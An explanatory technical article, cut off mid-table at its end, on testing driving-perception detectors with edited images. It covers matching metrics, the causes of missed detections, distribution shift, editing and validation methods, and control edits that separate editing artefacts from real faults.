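# Testing driving perception on synthetic images and telling faults from distribution shift

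## What a failure on an edited driving image can mean

Automated vehicles use perception software to turn camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects, including other road users, and their positions. For images, this software usually uses a detector, a model trained to find objects in a picture. Engineers test detectors on photographs of real roads and on edited photographs, in which software has added, removed or changed something. When a detector fails on an edited image, the cause may be the scene or the editing, and the two need different repairs.

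Suppose a detector finds all three parked cars in a street photograph. An engineer then renders a pedestrian onto the road ahead and runs the detector again, and it finds the cars but not the pedestrian. With good editing, such misses are rare but do happen. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, rendered pedestrians and cars into real driving scenes and ran a standard detector to confirm that the objects were recognisable. It found them in 99.3% of the 51,118 images. In most of the roughly 350 others, the object was poorly lit or only partly in view. The detector missed more in the dataset with the wider lens and more night scenes, where it failed to find 4.2% of crossing pedestrians two seconds ahead of the vehicle.

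The engineer cannot tell from the miss alone whether the detector would also overlook a real person in the same spot. Engineers accept that uncertainty because some scenes are too rare or too dangerous to photograph, such as a person stepping out half a second before impact. Whoever inserts the pedestrian also knows where it is, so no one has to label the image by hand. And software can change one thing while everything else stays fixed. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) stress this advantage in their review, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, but warn that the conclusions are only as good as the synthetic images are faithful. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) already describes inserting objects into photographs to provoke detector mistakes.

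Darkening real images can reveal a failure that the original test set misses. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested a detector on sliced images containing 9,650 labelled instances of 4,690 people. The detector did about equally well at every light level, but fewer than 100 of the instances were very dark. The researchers then took 500 well-lit instances and darkened the raw sensor images step by step, imitating the camera's noise and keeping the labels. Performance fell steadily, and at the lowest light levels the detector found nobody. The camera's gain was held fixed in this test, whereas a real camera would often adjust it.

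### Boxes, matches and misses

For each object it finds, a detector returns a box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score is the probability of being right only if the detector is calibrated. Engineers discard detections that score below a chosen threshold and compare the rest with the boxes annotators have drawn around the actual objects.

The comparison rests on intersection over union, or IoU:

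IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 60 pixels wide and the detector draws a box of the same size, but 15 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 45 pixels of width and together cover 75, so the IoU is 0.6. If the box is 25 pixels off, the IoU drops to 35/85, or 0.41. With the common cut-off of 0.5, only the first box counts as a match.

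A true object without a matching detection is a miss, and a detection without a matching true object is a false detection. The box that sits 25 pixels off therefore counts as a false detection, and the pedestrian it fails to match counts as a miss. Edited images also need a check against the source image, the photograph before editing. Theodoridis and colleagues counted an inserted pedestrian as found only if a "person" detection with a score of at least 0.5 overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5, and if the detector had reported no such person there in the source image. Without this check, the detector could be credited with finding the inserted pedestrian when it had only detected a real one standing behind. But the check can also record a miss when the detector did find the inserted pedestrian, if it had already detected a real one in the same place.

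Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, ran Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text prompt, on 179 real street images with the prompt "object". At a low score threshold of 0.1, it found 154 of the 179 labelled objects and produced 1,888 detections that were false according to the labels. Some of those were probably real things, since not every object in these images has a label.

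### Five explanations for one miss

The most serious possibility for safety is that the detector has trouble with what the image shows and would miss a real pedestrian in the same setting. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects from everyday photographs onto new backgrounds and found that five detectors missed between 90% and 227% more of them. To look for the same weakness in unedited photographs, they ranked 36,335 objects by how strongly each kind of object is associated with that kind of scene. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the fifth with the weakest association than in the middle fifth. These photographs differ in many ways besides their backgrounds, so the comparison is less controlled, but finding the pattern in unedited images is good evidence that the detectors rely on context.

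The detector may instead be reacting to an artefact, an unintended trace of the editing. Theodoridis and colleagues lit their inserted figures with diffuse light only, so a pedestrian on a sunny street casts no directional shadow. A detector might score such a figure lower than a real pedestrian. Artefacts can also help a detector and so hide a weakness. When Mütze and colleagues pasted plain white ovals onto the road, Grounding DINO reported an object at 175 of 179. With grey ovals, the count was 162. It reacted to only 1 of 16 patches copied from elsewhere on the road, and to none of 21 places where the editing software had painted in only background. The last two samples are small, but the results suggest that strong contrast triggered the detections and that a faint seam usually does not.

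Sometimes the test is wrong because the image is invalid or wrongly labelled. A valid image shows a scene that could occur and has a known right answer, and an edit can break either condition. Mütze and colleagues used inpainting, in which a generative model fills a marked region with new content, and had to discard images where the model had produced no object. In another of their datasets, the new objects were smaller than their labelled boxes, so the researchers lowered the cut-off for box overlap (IoU) to 0.1. *EditInspector* (2025) describes edits that also erase nearby objects when the edited region is much larger than the new object. Software catches only some of these errors. According to *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), earlier automatic validity checkers agreed with human judges at most 78% of the time.

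A label may also have been wrong before any editing. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate KITTI, a well-known set of driving images, and ended up with 60% more objects. Part of the increase comes from regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left out, and most of the added objects are small, hidden or crowded together. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed reduces the missing labels from 57% of the original total to 2.4%. Gaps like these mainly cause correct detections of background traffic to be counted as false, so they are a poor explanation for a missed pedestrian that the engineer deliberately added.

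Processing can change parts of an image that nobody meant to edit. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, show that a common kind of inpainting compresses and rebuilds the entire image, which weakens fine detail far from the edit. Ordinary file handling can also affect results. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that accuracy drops when training and deployment use different tools to decode images, and lists resizing as a second cause. Heavy JPEG compression mostly makes detectors miss objects, and these misses made up about half of the errors at very low quality in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020). Theodoridis and colleagues ruled out unintended image changes as an explanation by checking automatically that each edited image differed from its source only at the inserted object and its shadow.

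The remaining explanation is chance near the threshold. Most detectors give the same score each time they run on the same image, so "chance" means that a trivial difference pushed the score across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a detected pedestrian into a miss. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) gives an example in which only the prompt changed. A detector drew the same box around the same person with a score of 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human", and only the higher score cleared the threshold of 0.10. The effect is common in video, where *Albireo* (2026) uses "detector flicker" for cases in which an object stays visible but its score drops below the threshold for a frame, for instance because of motion blur.

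An engineer can check for a threshold effect by looking at the boxes the detector proposed below the cut-off. A box around the pedestrian with a score of 0.48 fits a threshold effect. If there is no box at all, the failure has another cause. Zlotnikov and colleagues found missing boxes in their most mismatched scenes, where the share of objects with any overlapping candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the surviving candidates fell by only about 3%.

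A failure on a single image can have more than one cause. For example, a slightly wrong shadow may lower a pedestrian's detection score by a few hundredths, which matters only because the pedestrian was already hard to see. Control edits, which pass through the same software but leave out the change under test, help separate these causes. Failures caused by something other than the scene can also be harmful. A detector that makes errors when images come from a different decoder will make them in a vehicle that uses that decoder.

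### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering the service it should. An error is a wrong state inside the system that can lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant until some input triggers it.

Suppose the training images contained almost no pedestrians in dark clothing, and this left a defect in the trained model. The defect is a fault, and it has no effect as long as everyone on the road wears bright colours. If a pedestrian in a dark coat appears and is missing from the vehicle's list of objects, the missing entry is an error. If the vehicle then drives on when it should have braked, that is a failure. These terms depend on where the system boundary is drawn, so for the team that supplies the detector, the missing entry is already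 a failure. Machine-learning papers also blur the distinction, since they tend to use "error" for any wrong output.

A perception fault is a defect in a sensor, the software or the model that can make perception output wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort the causes of wrong predictions into development faults, physical faults and faults of interaction with the surroundings. They point out that it is hard to predict which images will trigger a development or physical fault, especially when the images look ordinary. Testing on edited images is one way to search for images that do.

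### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives and those it was trained or tested on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives formulas for the main kinds. Here, x is the image and y is the right answer.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, while the right answer for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. One example is a model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

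In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the way each class looks, stays the same. A vehicle developed in a suburb with few cyclists and then sent to a city full of them encounters label shift, even if the cyclists look the same. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with an entirely new class, but this example fits their formula badly because a class without training examples has no earlier appearance to hold constant. Treating new classes as a separate problem is clearer.

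In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. Annotators might decide to label a person on an electric scooter a "rider" instead of a "pedestrian", which changes the right answer for the same photograph. Penquitt and colleagues produced something very close to this with new labels for the KITTI dataset. One detector trained on the original labels scored 78.5 out of 100 on average precision, a standard summary of detection quality, when they tested it against those labels, and 27.3 when they tested it against the new ones.

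A fault is a defect in the system, and a shift is a difference between two sets of inputs, so one can cause the other. Hodge and colleagues note that system faults can cause covariate shift, for example when a camera produces blurred images or a worn mounting lets it vibrate. A shift can also activate a dormant fault, as in the dark coat example. But a fault can produce wrong outputs on ordinary inputs too, without any shift.

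### Usual and unusual inputs, right and wrong outputs

Whether an input resembles the training data is a separate question from whether the model's output is right. Dario and colleagues stress that models can handle unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones, so all four combinations occur.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | Keep the image and rerun it after every software change. | Check the label, then look for a perception fault. |
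| **Unusual input** | Record the success, and test more images of the kind before relying on it. | Check the sensor. Then decide whether the vehicle has to handle this condition at all. |

A model can fail on a traffic sign for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Hodge and colleagues describe a sign that a model never learned because of how its developers set up the training. If the sign is common, the model is giving a wrong output on a usual input. More photographs of the sign may not help, and the developers need to fix the training. Hodge and colleagues also mention a rare sign that appears in only a few training images, where the obvious remedy is more data, and a Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe. The Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is meant to drive in, and the sensible response is to keep the car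 out of places where it would meet one.

The two mixed cases are hardest for a monitor, a component that checks perception while the vehicle runs. If it reacts only to unusual inputs, it will raise alarms over images the detector handles well and miss the detector's failures on ordinary streets.

Editing can make an ordinary driving scene unusual. A pedestrian on a crossing in daylight is a very common sight, but the same pedestrian without a proper shadow may resemble nothing in the training data. If the detector misses that pedestrian, it has failed on an unusual input, and collecting more photographs of daytime crossings may address a problem the detector does not have.

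## Making edited test images and checking each one

An engineer can add a pedestrian to a street photograph by rendering a 3D figure into it or by using a generative model, or can rebuild the whole street in software and place the figure there. Each method leaves different traces in the image, so when a detector fails, the explanations the engineer must rule out depend on the method.

### Five ways to edit a driving image

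Rendering a 3D object into the photograph gives the most control. Graphics software draws a person or car at a chosen position, as the vehicle's camera would have seen it, and can leave every pixel outside the object and its shadow unchanged. But the object's lighting, sharpness and noise may not match the photograph, and the software has to work out which parts of the object a parked car in front of it should hide.

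Inpainting, which refills a marked region, gives the engineer less control over the size and pose of what appears. The region can be very large. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) kept only the road and repainted everything around it, for example as a desert or a forest. They also tried a second pass that reworks the entire image to blend the old and new parts, though this could change the road.

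Instruction editing needs only the image and a sentence such as "change season to autumn". The whole image passes through the model, so anything in it can change. Baresi and colleagues describe two settings with opposing effects. The road may change shape if the model follows the text too closely, and the edit may barely appear if it follows the original image too closely.

Translating the whole image, for instance from day to night, deliberately changes nearly every pixel. The objects and layout should stay the same, but a simple pixel comparison can't confirm that they did. Baresi and colleagues first made such images with diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. The models took roughly 1 to 2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look drastically different, which is a problem when testing on video. The researchers therefore used the diffusion models'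 output to train a faster network for each new condition. This network took only 12 milliseconds per image and produced more consistent frames.

The remaining method reconstructs a recorded street as a 3D scene and renders it from any viewpoint. It suits tests in which the vehicle's reaction changes what the camera captures next. But as Theodoridis and colleagues point out, the software regenerates the entire image. A comparison with the original recording therefore mixes the effects of an added pedestrian and imperfect reconstruction.

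| Method | Intended change | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering an object into a photograph | The object and its shadow | Wrong light, sharpness or overlap at the object |
| Inpainting | The marked region | Wrong size or content in the region, and lost detail elsewhere if the software keeps the model's whole output |
| Instruction editing | Whatever the sentence names | Changes anywhere in the image |
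| Translating the whole image | Weather, light or season | Altered road shape, signs or small objects |
| Re-rendering a reconstructed scene | Objects, movement or viewpoint | Reconstruction errors anywhere in the image |

Poor images can make a method look good at finding failures. Baresi and colleagues compared inpainting, inpainting with the extra pass, and instruction editing on pictures from a driving simulator. People rated the instruction-edited images as the least realistic, and those images also exposed the most failures. In the conditions furthest from its training data, a steering network called DAVE-2 left its lane 66 times with instruction editing, 7 times with inpainting and 4 times with the extra pass. The researchers say the likely reasons for the additional failures include the images' lower realism and their greater distance from the training images.

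### How ReactBench-AD inserts an object

Theodoridis and colleagues built ReactBench-AD to test models that turn camera images into a planned path. They took real scenes from two datasets, NAVSIM and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles, and made twelve edited versions of each. Each version adds one of three objects (a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car) at one of four distances.

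The software places the object where the vehicle's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recorded drive, so the vehicle would have hit it on its recorded path. A crossing pedestrian walks towards this point at 1.4 metres per second. The software checks that the spot is free using data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The box that the object would fill must contain fewer than five laser returns more than 15 cm above its base. For a crossing pedestrian, the software repeats this test every 25 cm along the remaining path, which keeps the figure from walking through a parked car.

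Next, the software finds the ground where the figure will stand by fitting a flat plane to the laser returns within 4 metres. It accepts the fit only if at least 80 returns lie within 12 cm of the plane, their typical deviation is at most 9 cm and the slope is no steeper than 22%. It then places the figure on the plane, tilted no more than 2 degrees from vertical because people stand upright on slopes.

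The 3D program Blender renders the object, and the software then distorts the result to match each camera's lens. The software takes the light's colour from the sky in the photograph and its strength from the brightness of the image. To make a contact shadow, the software renders the object above an invisible plane that catches only shadow, then transfers the darkening to the road. This makes the object's feet appear to touch the road, although the sun's longer shadow is still missing.

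Parts of the object may have to disappear behind things in the scene. A depth model estimates the relative distance of every pixel, and the laser measurements convert these estimates into metres. Suppose a pixel of the inserted object is at distance *d* from the camera. The software treats it as hidden if the scene at that pixel is closer than

*d* − max(0.55 m, 0.045 × *d*)

For a pedestrian 20 metres away, the margin is 0.9 metres, so a parked car two metres in front can hide the legs, but a bollard half a metre in front cannot. The margin allows for errors in the depth estimate, and the software also looks for laser evidence of a closer object before it hides anything substantial. Both precautions keep it from hiding parts that should be visible, but they also make it miss some real obstructions.

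A rendered figure is too sharp and clean for a photograph, so the software blurs it slightly, adds noise like that in the surrounding image, and shifts its colours towards those around it. A neural network then adjusts the colours further, except on very small objects in the NVIDIA scenes. The software then compares the edited image with its source to confirm that only pixels of the object and its shadow differ. An instruction-edited image would be very unlikely to pass this test, but the test doesn't check whether the new pixels look right.

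### Checking the composites

Because the software can miss obstructions, Theodoridis and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen views from the NVIDIA scenes. They found no object drawn over something that should have hidden it, and no object hidden when nothing stood in front of it. If 3% of all such views contained an occlusion error, the chance of drawing 100 without one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%.

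The audit covers only views in which at least 500 pixels of the object are visible. This leaves out many distant pedestrians and any pedestrian that the software wrongly hid almost completely, even though the audit was meant to find that kind of error.

The separate detector that found 99.3% of the inserted objects provides a second check. It found at least 99.7% of each kind of object in the NAVSIM scenes and between 97.5% and 98.6% in the NVIDIA scenes. These rates show that the objects are recognisable, but they are weaker evidence that the objects look realistic, since a detector can also respond to crude shapes such as the white ovals that Mütze and colleagues pasted onto roads.

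ReactBench-AD's main finding is that all six driving models reacted weakly and failed to avoid a collision in most cases. Even in the best case, where the model Alpamayo 1.5 faced a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans were unsafe.

The models might have ignored the objects because they looked artificial. To test this, the researchers chose 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed only the speed reported to the model, so that a collision appeared to be 0.5 to 2 seconds away. They ran this test on the three models that take a single frame as input, because a sequence of frames would have revealed the true speed.

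None of the three models produced a safe plan when the collision was one second away or less. At 1.5 seconds, when braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough, at most 1% of the plans were safe. At 2 seconds, 23% to 29% were safe. These models also fail to brake for real vehicles, so we don't need artefacts to explain their failures. This check did not cover pedestrians or the other three models, so the evidence for them is less complete.

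Theodoridis and colleagues also trained one of the models, ReCogDrive, to brake for inserted objects. It could have learned to brake at any trace of editing, so they included training images with the objects beside the vehicle's path, where braking was unnecessary. After this training, the share of safe plans in the same 308 real scenes rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. Those scenes contain no editing traces, so the model must have learned something about blocked roads.

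### Is the scene possible, and is the label still true?

Each edited image needs four checks, regardless of the editing method: whether the scene is possible, whether the label is still correct, whether the intended edit was made, and whether anything else changed. Research on the first two checks began mostly with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the intended set. Their definition doesn't require realism. A digitally altered dog may look strange and still be recognisable as an animal. This is too lenient for driving tests, since a pedestrian floating above the road is easy to recognise but physically impossible.

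Riccio and Tonella studied five programs that produce images until a classifier makes a mistake. The images showed handwritten digits, house numbers or everyday objects. Two people from a group of 220 judged each image. The automatic validators accepted 84% of the images, and their results matched the people's judgments in 78% of cases.

Changed labels were a bigger problem. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit. For one program, people judged 90% of the images valid, but only 9% of those had kept their label. If such a program turns a 5 into a clear 1 and the classifier answers "1", the test counts a failure although the classifier is right.

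The validators in this study use a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images, and they reject any new image that the network rebuilds badly. This measures resemblance to the training data, which is only loosely related to validity. The validators rejected many digits on backgrounds that were not fully black, although people could read them. They also accepted some pictures that people saw as an incoherent patchwork.

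*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with newer image generators and 364 human assessors. It compared diffusion models with two older designs, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. The older designs often did better on digits, while the diffusion models did best on more complex pictures. The table shows the results of both checks for the diffusion models' images, at the smaller of two settings for how much the program initially alters an image.

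| Images | Fooled the classifier | Also valid | Also kept the label | Share of apparent failures that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Pizzas | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |

An image counted as valid only if both assessors judged it valid, so the shares are on the low side. Even so, nearly all the teddy bear images were valid, but only about half of those still showed a teddy bear. A tester who checked only validity would have reported about twice as many failures as there were.

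Both studies examined only images that had already fooled a classifier. A program that searches for wrong answers tends to collect images whose correct labels have changed, because changing the object is an easy way to change the classifier's answer. The percentages would probably be better for edits made without such a search. They are also weak evidence about street scenes. But an engineer who edits many driving images and looks only at the failures is making the same kind of selection.

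Whether an edit changes the right answer also depends on the task. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian after snow is added to the image, so a detector's label stays correct. But snow makes the road slippery, so the right steering may change. Baresi and colleagues left rain and snow out of their steering tests for this reason.

Editing an image can make its original correct answer wrong. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserted hazards such as collapsed road surfaces into real scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The human driver's recorded path might then lead through the hazard, so it could no longer serve as the correct answer. *ExceptionDrive* instead marked an area that the vehicle must not enter and defined a safe distance from it. A plan scores 0 if the vehicle enters the area and 1 if it keeps the full distance, with partial credit in between. Each of the seven planners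 tested entered the area in more than 78% of the edited scenes, and the best average score was 0.21.

### An automatic check of road shape

Baresi and colleagues built a validator for edits that must preserve the road's shape. A segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a class, marks the road in the source image and in the edited one. A similarity measure then compares the two road areas on a scale from 0 to 1, and the validator accepts edits that score 0.9 or above. In one example, an edit in which the road still ran straight scored 0.983, and one in which it had begun to turn left scored 0.732.

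The validator rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the images inpainted with the extra pass, and fewer than 1% of those made with plain inpainting. The low rate for plain inpainting is unsurprising because it did not change the road pixels.

To test the validator, the researchers showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road was the same in both. For 87 of the pairs, at least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer.

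| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| **Validator accepted** | 48 | 3 |
| **Validator rejected** | 16 | 20 |

The study reports a false-positive rate of 3%, meaning that the validator wrongly accepted 3 of all 87 pairs. The term usually means the share of invalid images that the validator accepts, which here is 3 of 23, or 13%. An engineer who tests on the accepted images needs to know what share of those are invalid, which is 3 of 51, or about 6%. With so few cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

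The distinction matters because Baresi and colleagues chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected pairs. Real batches have a different mix, which would change the 3% and the 13%. The 6% applies better to real batches because it concerns only accepted images, though it could still differ between editing methods. These figures exclude the 21 pairs on which people could not agree, which may well be the hardest to judge.

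The rate also covers only mistakes in the road's shape, so an edit that kept the shape but erased a pedestrian, changed a traffic sign or left a visible seam would count as valid. For tests in a more complex simulator, the researchers extended the validator to pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights, but their human study covers only the road.

The 16 wrongly rejected pairs are also a problem, although Baresi and colleagues consider them less serious because the software can generate another image. A segmentation model may fail to identify the road precisely because the new scene is dark or unfamiliar. In that case, the validator removes some of the conditions that the engineer most wanted to test.

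### Did the edit happen, and did anything else change?

An edited image can show a possible scene with a correct label and still be useless as a test, for instance if the editor ignored the request. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) check for this automatically in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. They edit images, including some driving scenes, to test whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can explain their answers consistently.

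Their software first finds the object that the edit concerns and draws a mask around it. For an added object it looks in the edited image, and for a changed or removed one it looks in the source. It then lines up the two images and calculates two shares:

*r*(in) = changed pixels inside the mask ÷ all pixels inside the mask

*r*(out) = changed pixels outside the mask ÷ all pixels outside the mask

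The edit passes if the first share is above 10% and the second is below 30%. In a test on 128 edits, the check agreed with one human annotator in 90% of cases and with the other in 95%. The annotators agreed with each other in 87%.

These limits are too loose for a matched pair in a detector test. A parked car usually covers far less than 30% of the background, so an edit that adds a pedestrian and also erases the car can pass. Lowering the limit helps with instruction edits, although a generative editor may change many pixels slightly without altering anything a person would notice. Night and rain edits are supposed to change most of the background, so the second share is useless for them, and someone has to compare objects and road layout instead.

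In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used edited images to measure which changes most affect driving models' internal image representations. To remove a leading car, they selected frames with a vehicle 5 to 30 metres ahead in the same lane. To add a pedestrian, they selected frames with no road user nearby in front. They also turned day into night and dry weather into heavy rain. Each editing instruction specified what to leave unchanged, such as the layout and all objects.

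Two annotators inspected every image against three written criteria. The target edit had to be complete; the road, other road users and viewpoint had to be unchanged; and the result had to look like a photograph without noticeable artefacts. If an image failed any criterion, the researchers generated a new version or switched to a different source image, until they had 400 good pairs for each of the four edits. They rejected 1.82% of the first attempts.

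That is far below the 48% that Baresi and colleagues' validator rejected for instruction editing. The editor used for *SparseWAM* is several years newer, which probably explains part of the gap. The checks also differed, since people reviewed the *SparseWAM* edits while Baresi and colleagues' validator applied a strict numerical threshold. People readily notice a missing car but are poor at spotting a slight loss of fine detail across the image, and a detector may react to both. Engineers can look for these subtle effects with control edits, for example by sending an image through the editor without asking for a meaningful change.

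Reviewing thousands of images by hand is laborious, so Luo and colleagues gave much of the work to vision-language models. They began with 850 scenes and 21 kinds of hazard, or 17,850 combinations. They first used a model to judge whether each hazard could plausibly appear in each scene, and kept 3,446 combinations, about 19%. The model also chose where to place the hazard and wrote the editing instructions. Screening the combinations first avoided using computing time to edit implausible scenes.

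A model checked each edit for the correct hazard, physical plausibility, visibility, agreement between the camera views and preservation of the original scene. It also checked whether the hazard created a clear conflict for the driver. People inspected the low-scoring edits and a random sample of the accepted ones. The final set contains 3,181 images.

A manual check of 168 approved images found 5 faulty ones. This suggests that about 3% of the final set, or roughly 95 images, is bad. The set is still accurate enough to show that planners fail in most of the scenes, but it is less reliable for studying a rare failure, because a handful of bad images could account for many of the cases.

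The manual check also didn't cover good images that the model rejected. Because every stage used vision-language models, errors that the models share could go undetected. If a model hasn't learned how road works are laid out, it may specify an impossible arrangement of cones, and a similar model may then accept it.

### When a detector selects its own test images

Many automatic checks use a detector, which makes testing circular when engineers use the checked images to test similar detectors. In Ding and colleagues' check, for example, the software has to find an added pedestrian in the edited image before it can verify the edit. If it can't, it has no region in which to measure the change, and the edit is likely to fail. The software allows one retry and excludes edits that still fail. The check may therefore remove images where the pedestrian is present but hard to see, along with those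 where the editor never drew one.

Suppose an engineer adds one visible pedestrian to each of 1,000 images, then discards the 100 images in which a filtering detector misses the added pedestrian. The detector under test misses 20 pedestrians in the remaining 900 images, a miss rate of 2.2%. It would have missed another 60 in the discarded images, so its miss rate on the full set is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. If the engineer had used the same detector with the same threshold for filtering and testing, the measured miss rate would have been zero, because the filter would have removed every image in which the detector missed the pedestrian.

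If the editing had failed in 40 of the 100 discarded images and left no pedestrian in them, keeping every image would also have been a mistake. The filter cannot tell images with no pedestrian from images where it missed one, but a person usually can. Sending only the filter's rejections to human reviewers means they check 100 images instead of 1,000. They should also check a sample of the accepted images, because a filtering detector can mistake a malformed shape for a pedestrian.

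Labelling creates a similar circularity. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, added camouflage to photographs of military vehicles, used a detector called GroundingDINO to draw the boxes, and then trained a GroundingDINO detector on the labelled images. If the first detector overlooks a well-camouflaged vehicle or draws its box badly, the second is trained on that mistake. The researchers tested the trained detector on real photographs, where its average precision for vehicles camouflaged with foliage rose by 20.1 points. Mistakes in labelling the edited images could not inflate that result. If the researchers had also tested on edited images with automatic labels, such mistakes could have inflated the score, because the trained detector would have been marked correct for repeating the first detector's mistakes.

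Rendering avoids much of this problem because the label comes from the object's known position. Theodoridis and colleagues worked out each target box from the object's projected outline and the pixels that had changed, without using a detector. They used a separate detector to measure how recognisable the objects were, but kept the images in which it missed the object.

Filtering rules that don't use a detector can still remove hard cases. A scene entered ReactBench-AD only if the software could fit the ground reliably and place all three objects at every time step. The researchers also left out scenes in which the vehicle was almost standing still. They kept 3,228 samples from NAVSIM, whose test split has 12,146 according to Yang and colleagues, and 1,045 from 5,500 NVIDIA clips. The placement rules favour open roads with fairly even ground, so they are more likely to exclude crowded streets,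 where pedestrians are often half hidden.

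## Using control edits to find the cause of a failure

An edited image can pass every validity check and still differ from its source in unintended ways, because the editing software has decoded the file, perhaps resized it, passed it through a generative model and saved it again. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in a dry street but misses the same pedestrian after an edit adds rain. The rain may have caused the miss, but so may any of the processing steps, and comparing the edited image with the untouched source measures only their combined effect. Control edits separate these possible causes by repeating some of the steps without adding rain.

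In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) compared edited images with their sources to find which internal features of a small driving model respond to things like red lights and stop signs. They used an image editor to produce 615 altered road scenes and reran the model with the same recent motion and route, so that only the image differed. But the edits sometimes changed several things at once. In one example, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars, and the model could have reacted to any of these changes. The researchers acknowledge that imperfect edits may confound their results.

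They edited traffic lights in both directions, which gives some protection against mistaking editing artefacts for a response to the light. In their examples, turning a green light red shortened the planned path, and turning a red light green lengthened it. Artefacts from the same editor would probably push the path the same way in both cases, so the opposite responses suggest that the model reacted to the light's colour. Their main analysis includes no opposite edits for added stop signs and pedestrians.

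### Five controls

| Control | What the engineer does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Saves the source in the editor's format, resolution and frame rate | File handling |
| No-change edit | Sends the source through the editor with an instruction to change nothing | Changes the editor makes to any image |
| Recolouring | Changes the object's colour but keeps its shape, position and movement | Heavy editing around the object |
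| Harmless placement | Inserts the same object where it should not affect the result | A reaction to the object's artificial look |
| Matched real scene | Finds unedited footage of a similar situation | Any trace of editing |

Re-encoding takes the least effort of the controls and is a good place to start. If the detector stops finding the pedestrian after re-encoding alone, the generative model didn't cause the failure, and the engineer should look at how the vehicle decodes and resizes images.

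A no-change edit suits software that regenerates the whole picture. With inpainting, the engineer can instead mask an empty patch of road and ask for more road, as Mütze and colleagues did to check whether painted-in background triggered detections. Recolouring is a stronger test because the software has to rework the object itself. If the detector still finds a car after the software changes it from grey to yellow, heavy editing in that region doesn't by itself prevent detection.

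Placing an object where it is harmless works well as a control edit for driving models, which should brake for a pedestrian in their path but not for one standing well to the side. Theodoridis and colleagues used this control when they trained ReCogDrive with 11,742 images of objects beside the path and the same number of images of objects in it.

A detector should find a pedestrian anywhere, so the engineer needs a control scene where the pedestrian is easy to detect, rather than one where it is harmless. If the detector finds the same rendered figure in daylight against a plain wall, the rendering alone doesn't explain why it missed the figure in a dark street. The figure's size and lighting should stay as similar as possible, though the lighting has to match each scene.

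Matched real scenes avoid editing altogether, as in ReactBench-AD's test with real stationary vehicles, but two real scenes usually differ in many respects.

### Splitting a change into three effects

With a re-encoded version and a no-change edit, an engineer can divide the difference between the source and the edited image into three parts:

total change = re-encoding effect + editor effect + content effect

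Each part is a difference between two versions of the same scene:

re-encoding effect = result on re-encoded version − result on source

editor effect = result on no-change edit − result on re-encoded version

content effect = result on real edit − result on no-change edit

Suppose an engineer has 200 photographs, each with one pedestrian, and adds rain to all of them.

| Version | Pedestrians missed | Miss rate | Change from the row above |
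|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10 | 5% | |
| Re-encoded | 12 | 6% | +1 point |
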